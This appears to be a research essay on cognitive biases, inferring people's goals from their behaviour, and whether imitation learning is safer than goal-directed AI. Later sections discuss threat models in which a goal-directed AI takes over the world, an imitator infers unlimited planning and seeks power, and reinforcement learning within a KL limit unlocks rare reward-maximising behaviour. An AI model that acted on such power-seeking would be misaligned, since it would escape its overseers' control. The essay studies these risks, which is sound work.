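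Whether people avoid gambles out of taste or by mistake matters for prediction only in new situations. For example, a clear explanation of a gamble should make people less cautious if they were avoiding it because it was hard to evaluate, but should change little if they simply dislike risk. Experiments so far suggest that dislike of risk is the better explanation for small gambles, since people who understood the task best were at least as cautious as the others.

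### Biases with other sources

Limits on thinking don't easily explain why the same probability affects people differently depending on what is at stake. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid an electric shock, they would pay $7 at a 1% chance and $10 at a 99% chance. People were much less sensitive to probability when the outcome was frightening. A defender of the noise theory could reply that a shock is harder to value in dollars than a $20 loss, but that explanation would need a separate test.

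Bodily states affect choices too. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Hungry people chose unhealthy snacks more often, even when they would probably not be hungry at delivery. A model that predicted choices from how precisely people think would miss this effect unless it also had data on when they last ate.

Self-image poses a different problem because it distorts beliefs in one direction. David Eil and Justin Rao gave people information about how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness. People responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires but gave too little weight to bad news. A limited memory should affect both kinds of news alike. This kind of bias also varies by culture. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Steven Heine and Takeshi Hamamura found a clear self-serving bias among Westerners and, on average,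 none among East Asians. Differences in computing power seem an unlikely explanation for that gap.

### Can a cost explain anything?

A common objection to all resource-rational theories is that a researcher can make any behaviour look optimal by choosing the right penalty for mental effort. If Ruth always takes the slower road, we could say that the effort of thinking about the bridge outweighs the minutes she would save. The noise theories are just as flexible. For example, Gabaix and Laibson's model would produce gain–loss asymmetry if people expected future events to be slightly bad on average, but the model doesn't require that expectation.

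The goal is adjustable too. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* finds that a mind with few samples should code values differently depending on whether it wants to choose correctly as often as possible or earn as much as possible.

Several mechanisms can also produce the same bias. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) lists theories that derive distorted probabilities from imprecise coding, and Oprea describes others, including one in which people simply keep their noisy valuations within the range of possible prizes. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) derive several puzzling patterns from the difficulty of comparing a gamble with a price. Finding the fourfold pattern again therefore can't show which theory is right.

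Researchers can answer the objection by separately measuring, or deliberately changing, the penalties that the theory assumes. The anchoring experiments changed the penalties for time and error, and the theory would have failed if people had adjusted just as much when the penalty for time was high. Time pressure and memory load allow similar tests. Oprea's higher-stakes version is less conclusive because he paid five times as much but also switched from an online sample to students. Either change could explain why the fourfold pattern was weaker.

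Even a successful test of this kind shows only that people respond to the effort of thinking. To show that they make the best possible trade-off, researchers would have to know how much effort each step of thought takes and which alternatives were available. Bernheim and colleagues find it so hard to tell optimal shortcuts from poor ones that they avoid calling such choices mistakes. People tend to prune plans after a large loss whether or not doing so helps, which is a reason not to assume that a shortcut is optimal.

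### What a predictor could derive

A predictor can still use these theories without assuming optimality. It could derive some of the best-known shared biases from limits on time and precision: estimates stay too close to an anchor, valuations respond too weakly to probabilities, and people decline some small gambles worth taking and discount hyperbolically. Each theory is also short to describe, which helps when data are scarce.

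The predictor would predict the direction of these biases but not their size. It would still need records of behaviour to estimate how noisy people's impressions are, which amounts they consider typical and how they value their time. It probably couldn't use a single number for each person's precision. If one general limit caused all these biases, people who showed one strongly should tend to show the others, but in the study of 243 students the correlations between biases were below 0.20.

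Loss aversion is a doubtful case because noise produces it only with extra assumptions. Gain–loss asymmetry also needs an extra assumption, and explaining biases that come from fear, hunger or pride requires information about something other than computation. Cohen's fourth claim was about planning. Extending it to judgement would give a predictor a useful first guess about biases involving risk, delay and numbers, but would cover only part of the list of shared biases.

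## Must a predictor represent a bias as a bias?

A model can reproduce a bias without identifying it as one. Suppose a lamp is worth $60, but its asking price leads a buyer to value it at $64.29. A theory of anchoring divides this estimate into the lamp's worth and a $4.29 error caused by the asking price. A model trained on thousands of such estimates can correctly predict $64.29 without representing the $4.29 as an error.

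A predictor does not need to represent a bias as a bias in familiar situations, where it can imitate recorded behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes imitation as effective when data are plentiful and new situations resemble the recorded ones. Otherwise, modellers have to make stronger assumptions about where the behaviour comes from.

Suppose the city opens a second bridge, as high as the old one. Ruth will avoid it too if she avoids the old bridge because she dislikes heights, but she may well use it if the reason is her skid on the old one. Her past trips fit both explanations equally well, so predicting her choice requires knowing, or guessing, whether her habit reflects a goal or an error. Errors can also carry over to new situations, but not in the same way as goals. For example, someone who allows twenty minutes for a thirty-minute drive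 will probably also be late for trains. People's beliefs cause a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how behaviour only partly reveals what an agent believes about the world, which limits what anyone can predict after the world changes.

The distinction matters most in reward inference. A chauffeur who wants to serve Ruth's goals, not just imitate her, has to decide whether avoiding the bridge is one of those goals.

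### Four explanations of one route

To keep the example simple, suppose Ruth now takes the ring road every morning. Each row of the table explains this equally well.

| Ruth's goal | How she plans | What a helpful chauffeur would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To take the ring road | Perfectly | Take the ring road |
| To avoid the ring road | As badly as possible | Take the bridge |
| None | By fixed habit | Take either |
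| To arrive early | Well, except that the skid puts her off the bridge | Take the bridge |

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly. For any goal, some planning method leads from that goal to that policy. One such method ignores the goal and always produces the policy. Watching Ruth in more kinds of task would narrow down her goals if the observer knew that she planned perfectly, but it may not help otherwise. Whatever the chauffeur does, some goal that fits the recorded behaviour makes his choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

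Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't separate the first three rows from each other, or a goal from its opposite. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the goal and the planning method. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The explanations in the first three rows add only a few words to that program, such as "and wants nothing", so all three are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the goal and the planning method adds only two minus signs, so it barely changes the length.

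Most people would find the remaining explanation, in the fourth row, the most reasonable. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that it is much longer than the others, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to account for why arbitrary numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument.

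This part of the case is weaker. If Ruth pursues a goal with an imperfect planning method, the shortest program for her policy may already contain both the goal and the method. The other explanations would then need that program plus their extra words. If those words took five bits, a prior that halves with each bit would make the fourth explanation 32 times as probable as each of the others. But this preference would depend on a difference of a few bits, which varies with the programming language, and it would assume that the brain divides neatly into goals and a planner.

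Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about likely goals and reasonable planning that can't be learned from observation. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants. A predictor doesn't need them and can use any row of the table.

### Learning how someone plans

Modest assumptions might be enough. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using the two approaches that Shah described to Filan. One assumes that the person plans near-optimally, and the other assumes that some of the person's goals are known. Both also assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks.

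The researchers simulated 12 people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally. The others included short-sighted planners, hyperbolic discounters, and people who were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. Half of the 12 also made random errors. A neural network learned how each person planned and what they wanted. The researchers then planned optimally for the inferred goals and measured how much of the possible reward this earned. They also tested how well each method predicted moves after the walls in the grid changed.

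| Method | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Reward earned, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, knows some goals | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, starts from optimal planning and adapts | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network, starts from no assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
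| Exact calculation, assumes optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The network that started with no assumptions predicted behaviour best, even with the walls in new places, but it was the worst at inferring anyone's goals. A meaningless pair of goal and planning method can therefore still predict behaviour in mildly new situations, as long as the two are used together.

Both sets of assumptions improved on treating everyone as optimal or noisily rational. But the network planned only approximately. With the optimal person, each learning method scored about ten percentage points lower than the exact calculation. The exact calculation also beat both learning methods for the five biased people who made no random errors, although it wrongly assumed that they planned optimally. For these people, the network's own errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. With two of the people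 who did make random errors, however, the exact calculation earned less than 9% of the possible reward, while the network that knew some goals earned 79% and 91%.

Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since a person's biases may differ from task to task. Psychological studies have found weak correlations between biases, which supports this concern.

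### What happens if the assumed bias is wrong?

Observers can instead assume a particular bias, but they may pick the wrong one. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. The student has underestimated the work. A system that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

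Steinhardt and Evans simulate a similar case in *Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random errors assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she does it, the model treats the whole record as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to about where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

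A person's false beliefs can also mislead an observer. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk.

A model can predict accurately and still make such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100. A model that attributes the work to enjoyment is right 99% of the time. If it gives the work a probability of 0.99 every day, its log loss over the 100 days is 5.6 nats. A model with the right goal that gives each day's action a probability of only 0.94 has a loss of 6.2 nats, so the wrong explanation scores better. If the goal disappeared, only the model that assumes enjoyment would predict that the person carries on working.

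### Biases can reveal goals

An observer who knows a person's bias may learn more about what that person wants than they would if the person were rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A driver who plans well merges the same way whether or not she likes speed, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she does. A driver who plans only a short way ahead tries to overtake the car in front if she likes speed, even by leaving the road, but merges normally if she doesn't care about speed.

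In their simulation, the driver had one of four possible sets of preferences, so an observer who guessed had a log loss of 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.383. When the driver planned three steps ahead and the observer knew this, the loss fell to 0.690.

Random errors can be informative too. A perfectly rational driver always takes the better road, whether it is slightly better or far better. Under the noisily rational formula with β at 1, a driver picks the worse road 27% of the time when the difference in value is 1 and only 5% when it is 3, so how often she errs reveals how much more she values the better road. In small random environments, seven of the eight departures from rationality that the researchers tried were, at some strength, more informative than rational behaviour.

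The advantage depends on how the observer models the person. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational could give worse results than making no inference at all. Knowing the kind of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough to do better than the noisily rational model. All the people in these tests were simulated, partly because researchers can't look up a real person's goals to check the inference.

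### How accurate does the model have to be?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured errors in the assumed model of human behaviour by KL divergence, the measure used for predictors. They proved that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an enormous error in the inferred goals.

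In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an observer tries to infer whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person prefers low ones but has a strange attachment to a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be so narrow that this quirk barely affects the divergence, and so has almost no effect on prediction. But if the observer sees only one choice and it falls in that interval, they will wrongly conclude that the person prefers high numbers.

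Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because they require a quirk at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They also proved a reassuring result:

average squared error about the goal ≤ (2 / c) × KL

Here KL is the average divergence from the person's policy to the assumed model, in the situations the person actually meets, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the goal. If goals range from 0 to 1 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, a c of 0.5 means the squared error averages at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. With the same divergence and a c of 0.02, the bound is 1, which the squared error could not exceed anyway. Chan's well-planned merge looks the same whatever the driver wants, so c would be zero and the guarantee would not apply.

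The guarantee also requires *log-concavity*. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as the goal changes in one direction, it must not become attractive again as the goal keeps changing in that direction. Hong and colleagues found a small grid that violates this condition, where going up is best when the reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They then tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards an imitation of the players, its estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily. This is encouraging for shared biases, but the imitation pooled all ten players, so we can't tell from this test what happens when a model leaves out one person's quirk.

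### What has changed since 2019?

More recent methods have largely solved the problem of the inaccurate learned planner, at least in simulations. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer goals directly from behaviour, using examples in which they knew both. The network scored close to the maximum for all 12 simulated people in the 2019 test. In a robotics task, it inferred an object's target position from gestures that never picked the object up. Policies trained on the inferred goals covered 82% of the distance to the target, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true ones.

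The method needs many examples in which people's goals are known, and it needs people to keep behaving as they did in those examples. For real people, someone would first have to work out what the goals were. Examples collected from others would also lack any habit peculiar to Ruth.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* assumes instead that the goals are known. It simulates drivers who tend to overlook certain objects, then estimates these tendencies from how they drive. In scenes from real traffic, about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to estimate in a simpler grid, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to parked cars anyway.

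The researchers also tried modelling a driver who overlooked ice as one who liked driving on it, but the model fitted badly even with adjustable noise and impatience. The real driver used two icy patches about equally, while the model used the first and mostly avoided the second. This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong, because they allow a separate reward for every action in every situation. When the set of possible goals is more limited, we can sometimes tell from behaviour that an error was an error.

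*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even an observer who knows exactly how someone plans can't fully determine that person's rewards from their behaviour, because some bonuses and later deductions cancel out. This may not matter for prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that rewards inferred from observing someone in different environments can be usable in new ones, even if they remain partly undetermined, provided the observed environments respond differently enough to the same actions. A wrong assumption about how the person plans can go unnoticed, though. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's own.

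### When does a small quirk hide a goal?

Suppose Ruth's neighbour has a record of 10,000 of her decisions. Only ten are choices between the bridge and the ring road on dry mornings, and she took the ring road in nine of them. He thinks she either wants to arrive early and takes the ring road, which is slower, by mistake one time in ten, or dislikes the bridge and takes it only one time in ten. Both explanations fit the other 9,990 decisions equally well, but the ten trips are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times more probable if she dislikes the bridge.

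Ignoring the habit and predicting the bridge nine times in ten would add only 0.0018 nats to the average loss per decision. But if the neighbour helps Ruth look for a new flat, he may rule out everything across the river, although she only wants a short drive to work.

He reaches the wrong conclusion because the quirk affects the only choices that distinguish the two goals, and because he doesn't consider it as an explanation. More trips of the same kind would make him more certain, since a repeatable error doesn't average out. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that assuming noisy rationality leads to the right plans, given unlimited data, only if people take the best action more often than any other, which Ruth doesn't do on the way to work.

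He could correct his mistake by observing Ruth's trips across other high bridges. He could also ask her, provided he assumes that she knows her own beliefs and goals, since she says that the bridge is safe and that she only cares about being on time. The quirk would also matter less if he used the inferred goal only to predict her usual commute.

An AI whose goal is to give people what they want may therefore have to understand a quirk that an imitator can simply copy. This qualifies Dai's point that a goal-directed AI can use a rougher model of people than an imitator can.

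## Does an imitator waste effort on quirks?

Ruth's chauffeur can copy her detour without understanding it, but he still has to learn it. Dai's objection in 2019 was that this kind of learning uses up resources. The argument has three steps:

1. Training penalises an imitator for every difference from what people do, but it penalises a goal-directed system only for earning less reward.
2. On most tasks, the goal-directed system therefore reaches a given level of ability with less data and computation.
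3. Taking over the world may be one of those tasks. The system would need to know little about human values except that people would probably oppose it, while a safe imitator would need to model those values accurately.

If all this is right, someone could build a dangerous goal-directed AI before anyone had an imitator good enough to stop it. Dai pointed out that reinforcement learners reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators did.

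### Cohen's replies

Cohen answered that an imitator only has to model people in situations they will actually face. If those people check videos for suspicious activity, the imitator needn't work out what they would do if they ran a spy network. A planner has to predict how people would respond to every plan it seriously considers, including the ones it rejects. The planner also can't ignore the biases that people share, and it must model a whole world, while the imitator models a few people.

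People act on their beliefs about the world, so the reply about the whole world is weaker than it seems. Cohen himself said that a model of a household must include the household's model of the world, and concluded that the two tasks looked about equally difficult.

On video games, he replied that the systems assume other players behave much as they do, so they don't have to learn a separate model of those players. When this assumption is false, agents can get in their partners' way, as the self-play agents in Overcooked kept doing with humans.

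Cohen granted that Dai's effect probably exists. He also agreed that reinforcement learning needs far less data than imitation for chess, and somewhat less for driving. He accepted that builders of goal-directed AI could start earning money sooner, from jobs that don't involve predicting people, and spend it on more computing power.

Cohen argued that the careful team could win the race anyway. He assumed that it has more computing power than its closest reckless rival, and that an AI must learn to predict people before it can take over. With ten times the computing power, the careful team could train its imitator in a tenth of the time, or have about ten copies running when the rival succeeds. Ten is far short of the thousand copies he thought might be enough. Dai doubted that an AI would need to predict people so well before it could take over.

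Cohen could have added that a learner usually picks up shared patterns before quirks, so developers could avoid most of the waste by stopping training early.

### What can a planner safely get wrong?

Suppose an AI has to have coffee ready when Ruth reaches the office. She takes the bridge with probability 0.1 and arrives in 30 minutes. Otherwise she takes the ring road, leaving it by the north exit (probability 0.6) or the south exit (0.3), and arrives in 35 minutes either way. If the AI's model gives each exit a probability of 0.45, the AI will time the coffee just as well. A predictor of her route would lose 0.051 nats per trip by making the same mistake.

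Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. A planner can work out how good a situation is under some policy by calculating

value = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and estimates of value, if this calculation gives the same results with either model. The coffee AI's model is value equivalent to the truth as long as only Ruth's arrival time matters.

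The paper also proves a result that supports Dai. When a model is too small to capture everything, the version that best predicts events may give wrong values, even if another version of the same size would give exactly the right values. Training for accurate prediction can therefore use up capacity that a planner needs for something else.

But the more policies and value estimates the planner uses, the fewer models remain equivalent. A world with 100 situations and five actions has 49,500 probabilities to learn. If the planner uses five independent policies and 20 independent value estimates, the model can still be wrong in up to 40,000 independent ways. With 100 independent value estimates, only the exact model remains equivalent. In the example, suppose the AI considers meeting Ruth at the north exit with her coffee. Its model gives this plan a 45% chance of success when the true figure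 is 60%, so the choice of exit now matters. Cohen makes this point about many possible plans.

A later result partly restores Dai's point. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) require a model to be right only about the total reward each policy earns in the long run, not about every step of the calculation. Many different models can meet this requirement even for all policies, and all of them lead to an optimal plan. They can be completely wrong about features that never affect reward, such as the background of an image. So a planner that considers every plan can still ignore some quirks, but only those that don't affect its reward under any plan.

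*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which shows that this kind of economy works in practice. MuZero makes up its own internal model of a game's rules and keeps whatever helps it plan. It achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games and was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model was poor at evaluating policies it hadn't seen in training, which limited how much further planning could improve MuZero's play. MuZero copes because its search favours actions for which the model is more accurate. A plan to take over the world would presumably be unlike anything the AI had tried, so a model of people that was accurate only for familiar plans might fail there.

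### The case of Go

The board game Go allows a direct comparison between learning from people and learning from a goal. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network only to predict the moves of professional players, and it predicted 55% of them correctly. When it played the moves it predicted, without looking ahead, it beat the traditional program GnuGo in 97% of games.

Three years later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Its network proposes moves and estimates who will win. A search then looks ahead and usually finds better moves than the network's. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger. Like an imitator, the network minimises log loss on moves, but those moves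 come from its own search instead of a person.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. The table shows how well the networks predicted professional games. The last column gives the squared error in predicting the winner, where always giving each side an even chance would score 0.25. (The paper's text names the human-trained network as the better predictor of winners, but the reported errors show the opposite.)

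| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error about the winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-trained, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player was worse at predicting people but defeated the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The larger version of the self-taught player also won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic method but had used human data.

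In Go, then, superhuman play did not require the details that an imitator has to learn. A network that had never seen a human game still predicted about half of professionals' moves, only about five percentage points fewer than the human-trained network. Most of what the human-trained network had learned about professionals was therefore also how to play Go well.

The goal-directed learner needed a lot of computation to learn without human examples. It played 4.9 million games in three days and ran 1,600 simulations for each move, or roughly 1.6 trillion simulations in total if a game lasts about 200 moves. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, so imitation was the quicker way to reach moderate skill.

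Go suits goal-directed learning unusually well because a program can simulate it exactly, every finished game has a winner, and a strong move is strong against any opponent. None of this is true of persuading a stranger, so Go supports Dai's argument only for tasks that don't depend on predicting people. Cohen had already conceded the argument for those tasks.

### Imitating only what matters

If exact imitation is wasteful, an obvious remedy is to score an imitator only on what matters. Exact imitation can also go badly wrong, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained in *Against mimicry*. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks them over on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so the robot matches the person most often by failing every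 time.

Log loss leads to the same result. Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of stacking quickly, whatever it tries to do. If it fails the rest of the time, its loss is 13.12 nats per attempt. If it instead fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly, its loss rises to 13.27, even though it is clearly more useful. Speed is irrelevant here, but log loss gives it as much weight as whether the blocks stay up.

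Christiano's fallback was to have the AI maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. This gives up the main attraction of an imitator, the simple assurance that it won't do anything its user wouldn't do.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the person should make the task easier to copy. A second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell the person's work from the imitator's. The person and the imitator each try to pass for the other, while the person still completes the task. In the block-stacking example, the person would learn to stack slowly. The method can teach only what both can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, it can't teach the robot to move. It also takes a lot of the person's time and requires them to understand what the evaluator is looking for. Cohen thought the method would do no better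 than ordinary imitation.

In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor (jessicat, 2016) suggested choosing in advance which features of human behaviour an imitator should match. If people answer a question with a number, the imitator could learn just the average and spread of their answers, then draw its own from a bell curve. It would lose their habit of rounding to the nearest ten, which may be fine. It could also infer people's goals and act as a noisily rational person with those goals would, but that leaves out shared biases as well as quirks. Either way, the designer has to know beforehand what is relevant, and one who didn't think of reading habits would produce a poor imitation of the manager who never reads past page one. Taylor also warned that an AI might be acting dangerously wherever it departs from the human way of doing a task.

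### Is predicting a person harder than being one?

Exact prediction may even require abilities that people don't have. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in 2023 in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, against the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. Suppose a web page lists products of two large prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Writing the list takes only multiplication, but predicting the primes from their product means factoring it, which can be far harder. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but giving that word a 20% probability in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the person. Exact prediction also means anticipating mistakes that people can make without foreseeing them.

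This seems to strengthen Dai's objection, since a quirk could take more effort to predict than to have. But a task can be almost impossible to do perfectly and still be easy to do fairly well. One commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the encrypted move still wins a third of the time.

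Another commenter replied that a predictor with limited resources would rarely use them on nonsense words. Doing so would barely reduce its log loss. Raising the correct word's probability from 1 in 50,000 to 20% reduces the loss on that word by 9.2 nats. If only one word in ten million is a nonsense word like this, the average reduction is about 0.0000009 nats per word.

The same commenter distinguished random errors, which are practically impossible to predict, from systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by copying the process that produces them. When a bias comes from a planning shortcut, copying the shortcut could even reduce the model's work, as it does the person's.

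### What happened after 2019

Dai expected developers to use a crude learning method and a great deal of computation to create an efficient learner, which would then need little data about people. Imitators would need large amounts of specific and expensive human data. But Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already a dominant way to train AI, since translation systems copied translators and image classifiers copied the people who labelled the images. He thought the problem with scaling such methods was that they might stop working, and that developers would then replace or augment them.

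Christiano's expectation fits later events better. Developers of general AI systems did use a crude method and a great deal of computation, but to predict human text. They then added reinforcement learning. The 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes earlier language models from those that came after a "pivot" to reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. This method rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematical problem.

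This history counts against the strongest form of Dai's argument. Training a model to predict text puts effort into every detail of how people write, yet it still led to general ability. The human data was easy to get because people had already written it. Text also avoids much of the problem with the blocks, since people and models both produce words. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* had anticipated that researchers would choose tasks that suit imitation in this way.

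The problem doesn't disappear completely. A textbook may print the answer to a long calculation without the working. A model that can't do the calculation in one step lowers its loss by guessing a plausible number, even though working through the steps would be more useful. Reinforcement learning can reward working through the steps because it checks only the result.

Developers' decision to add this stage supports the weaker form of Dai's argument, that matching people is an inefficient way to improve at tasks with a checkable goal. The stage also seems to remove some of the detail of human behaviour, since Ge and colleagues traced models' strict use of the expected-value rule to training in mathematical reasoning.

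Comparing the computation used in text prediction and reinforcement learning is unfair, because the reinforcement learner starts with everything the predictor learned. Suppose a correct answer is one particular sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that picks words at random would find it about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts, so it would practically never get a reward. A text predictor that is right once in a hundred attempts can start improving almost immediately. Even if reinforcement learning used only a tenth as much computation as text prediction, that wouldn't mean it could reach the same ability from nothing with a tenth of the computation.

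So it remains unknown whether a goal-directed system could reach general ability without human data, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and what that would take. The history also doesn't test Cohen's proposal directly. Web text comes from millions of people, most of whom contribute little, so a model can learn a great deal from it without learning many individual quirks. Recordings of a few households would contain much more about each person, but much less about everything else.

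Centaur's extra training was short, which suggests that a general model needs little further training to learn the details of human behaviour. But most of what such models learn is common to many people, so this is better evidence of how much training shared biases require than of how much quirks do.

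## Are errors about quirks harmless?

Cohen's second claim was that an imitator's errors about quirks are safe to ignore. He gave four reasons in the 2019 thread for not worrying much if an imitator gets human values slightly wrong:

- Its values would still be roughly human. Modelling a person as indifferent to human life would be an extreme error, not a small one.
- People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so imitations of people should too, even if they are in charge.
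- To know how its values differed from people's, an imitator would need an accurate model of people as well as its own inaccurate one. The accurate model alone would be simpler and would predict better.
- Operators could reward and punish an imitator as they would a person, so only something very unlike a person would rebel.

The argument about complexity suggests that an imitator wouldn't secretly exploit its own errors, though Cohen made a possible exception for *mesa-optimizers*, which are parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own. An error can also do harm without anyone exploiting it.

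### Could an imitator plan too well?

The AI researcher David Krueger raised that possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should come to explain their decisions as planning, but it probably won't get the planning exactly right. In Krueger's example, a person looks only a limited time ahead, and the learner infers a planner without that limit. Krueger thought this better-than-human planning was presumably simpler to describe, so a learner might find it first. Such a planner could be dangerous because gaining power helps with almost any long-term goal.

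The learner in this example has missed a limit that everyone shares, not a quirk, so Cohen could be right about quirks and still end up with a dangerous imitator.

Whether the learner keeps making this mistake depends on the evidence. Suppose a short horizon takes ten extra bits to describe, and the learner halves a model's weight for each bit. It then initially considers "no limit" 1,024 times as probable as "short horizon". Now suppose the person faces choices in which a short-sighted planner would take a quick reward 90% of the time and an unlimited planner only 10%. Each time the person takes the quick reward, the short horizon becomes nine times more probable relative to no limit. After three such choices "no limit" is still more probable, but after four the short horizon is about six times as probable. Choices on which the two planners agree don't change the odds.

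Cohen and Hutter replied to Krueger in 2025 that human data contain plenty of evidence against unlimited planning. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first take over the world to make sure of getting it right. People's recorded actions might happen to be optimal in a few contexts, but the learner would go wrong there only if it used a cumbersome model in which people plan perfectly in those contexts and act like people the rest of the time. Nobody could accidentally build a whole dataset of optimal actions either, since people generally can't recognise them.

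This argument is convincing for an imitator that has finished learning from ordinary records, especially since people's short horizons show up even in laboratory games of a few moves. Krueger called an earlier version very good, but he was thinking of neural networks, not ideal Bayesian predictors. He imagined a network suddenly discovering that people plan, and only later learning their heuristics and restrictions. The interval in between could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced algorithm to make any small change that leads to a better explanation, but their claim is about where training ends up and doesn't rule out such an interval.

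The interval is dangerous only if the network can plan well enough to seize power before it has learned people's most obvious limits, and only if its outputs affect the world during that time. When a network trains on old records, the training program scores its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Developers could therefore avoid much of the risk by not using half-trained networks, though they would need a way to tell when the interval was over.

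The chess model Maia-2 also had more skill than it displayed, but researchers found this in a fully trained network, so the finding doesn't show whether a network learns to plan before it learns people's limits.

### Behaviour that the records can't rule out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which the records provide no evidence against unlimited planning. They take any model that fits the records and add an instruction to maximise reward after some event that has never happened. The two models have made the same predictions so far, so the records can't distinguish between them. If the added instruction takes 30 bits to describe, the altered model has about a billionth of the original's weight.

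An imitator that draws its actions from its predictions would almost never behave like the altered model, which is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's point about cumbersome models. But later reinforcement learning can make such behaviour common. Developers often use it to improve a language model while limiting the KL divergence from the new behaviour to the original predictions. Always doing something that the predictor would do with probability p requires a divergence of only −ln p nats, so a limit of 21 nats is enough to allow a one-in-a-billion behaviour. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

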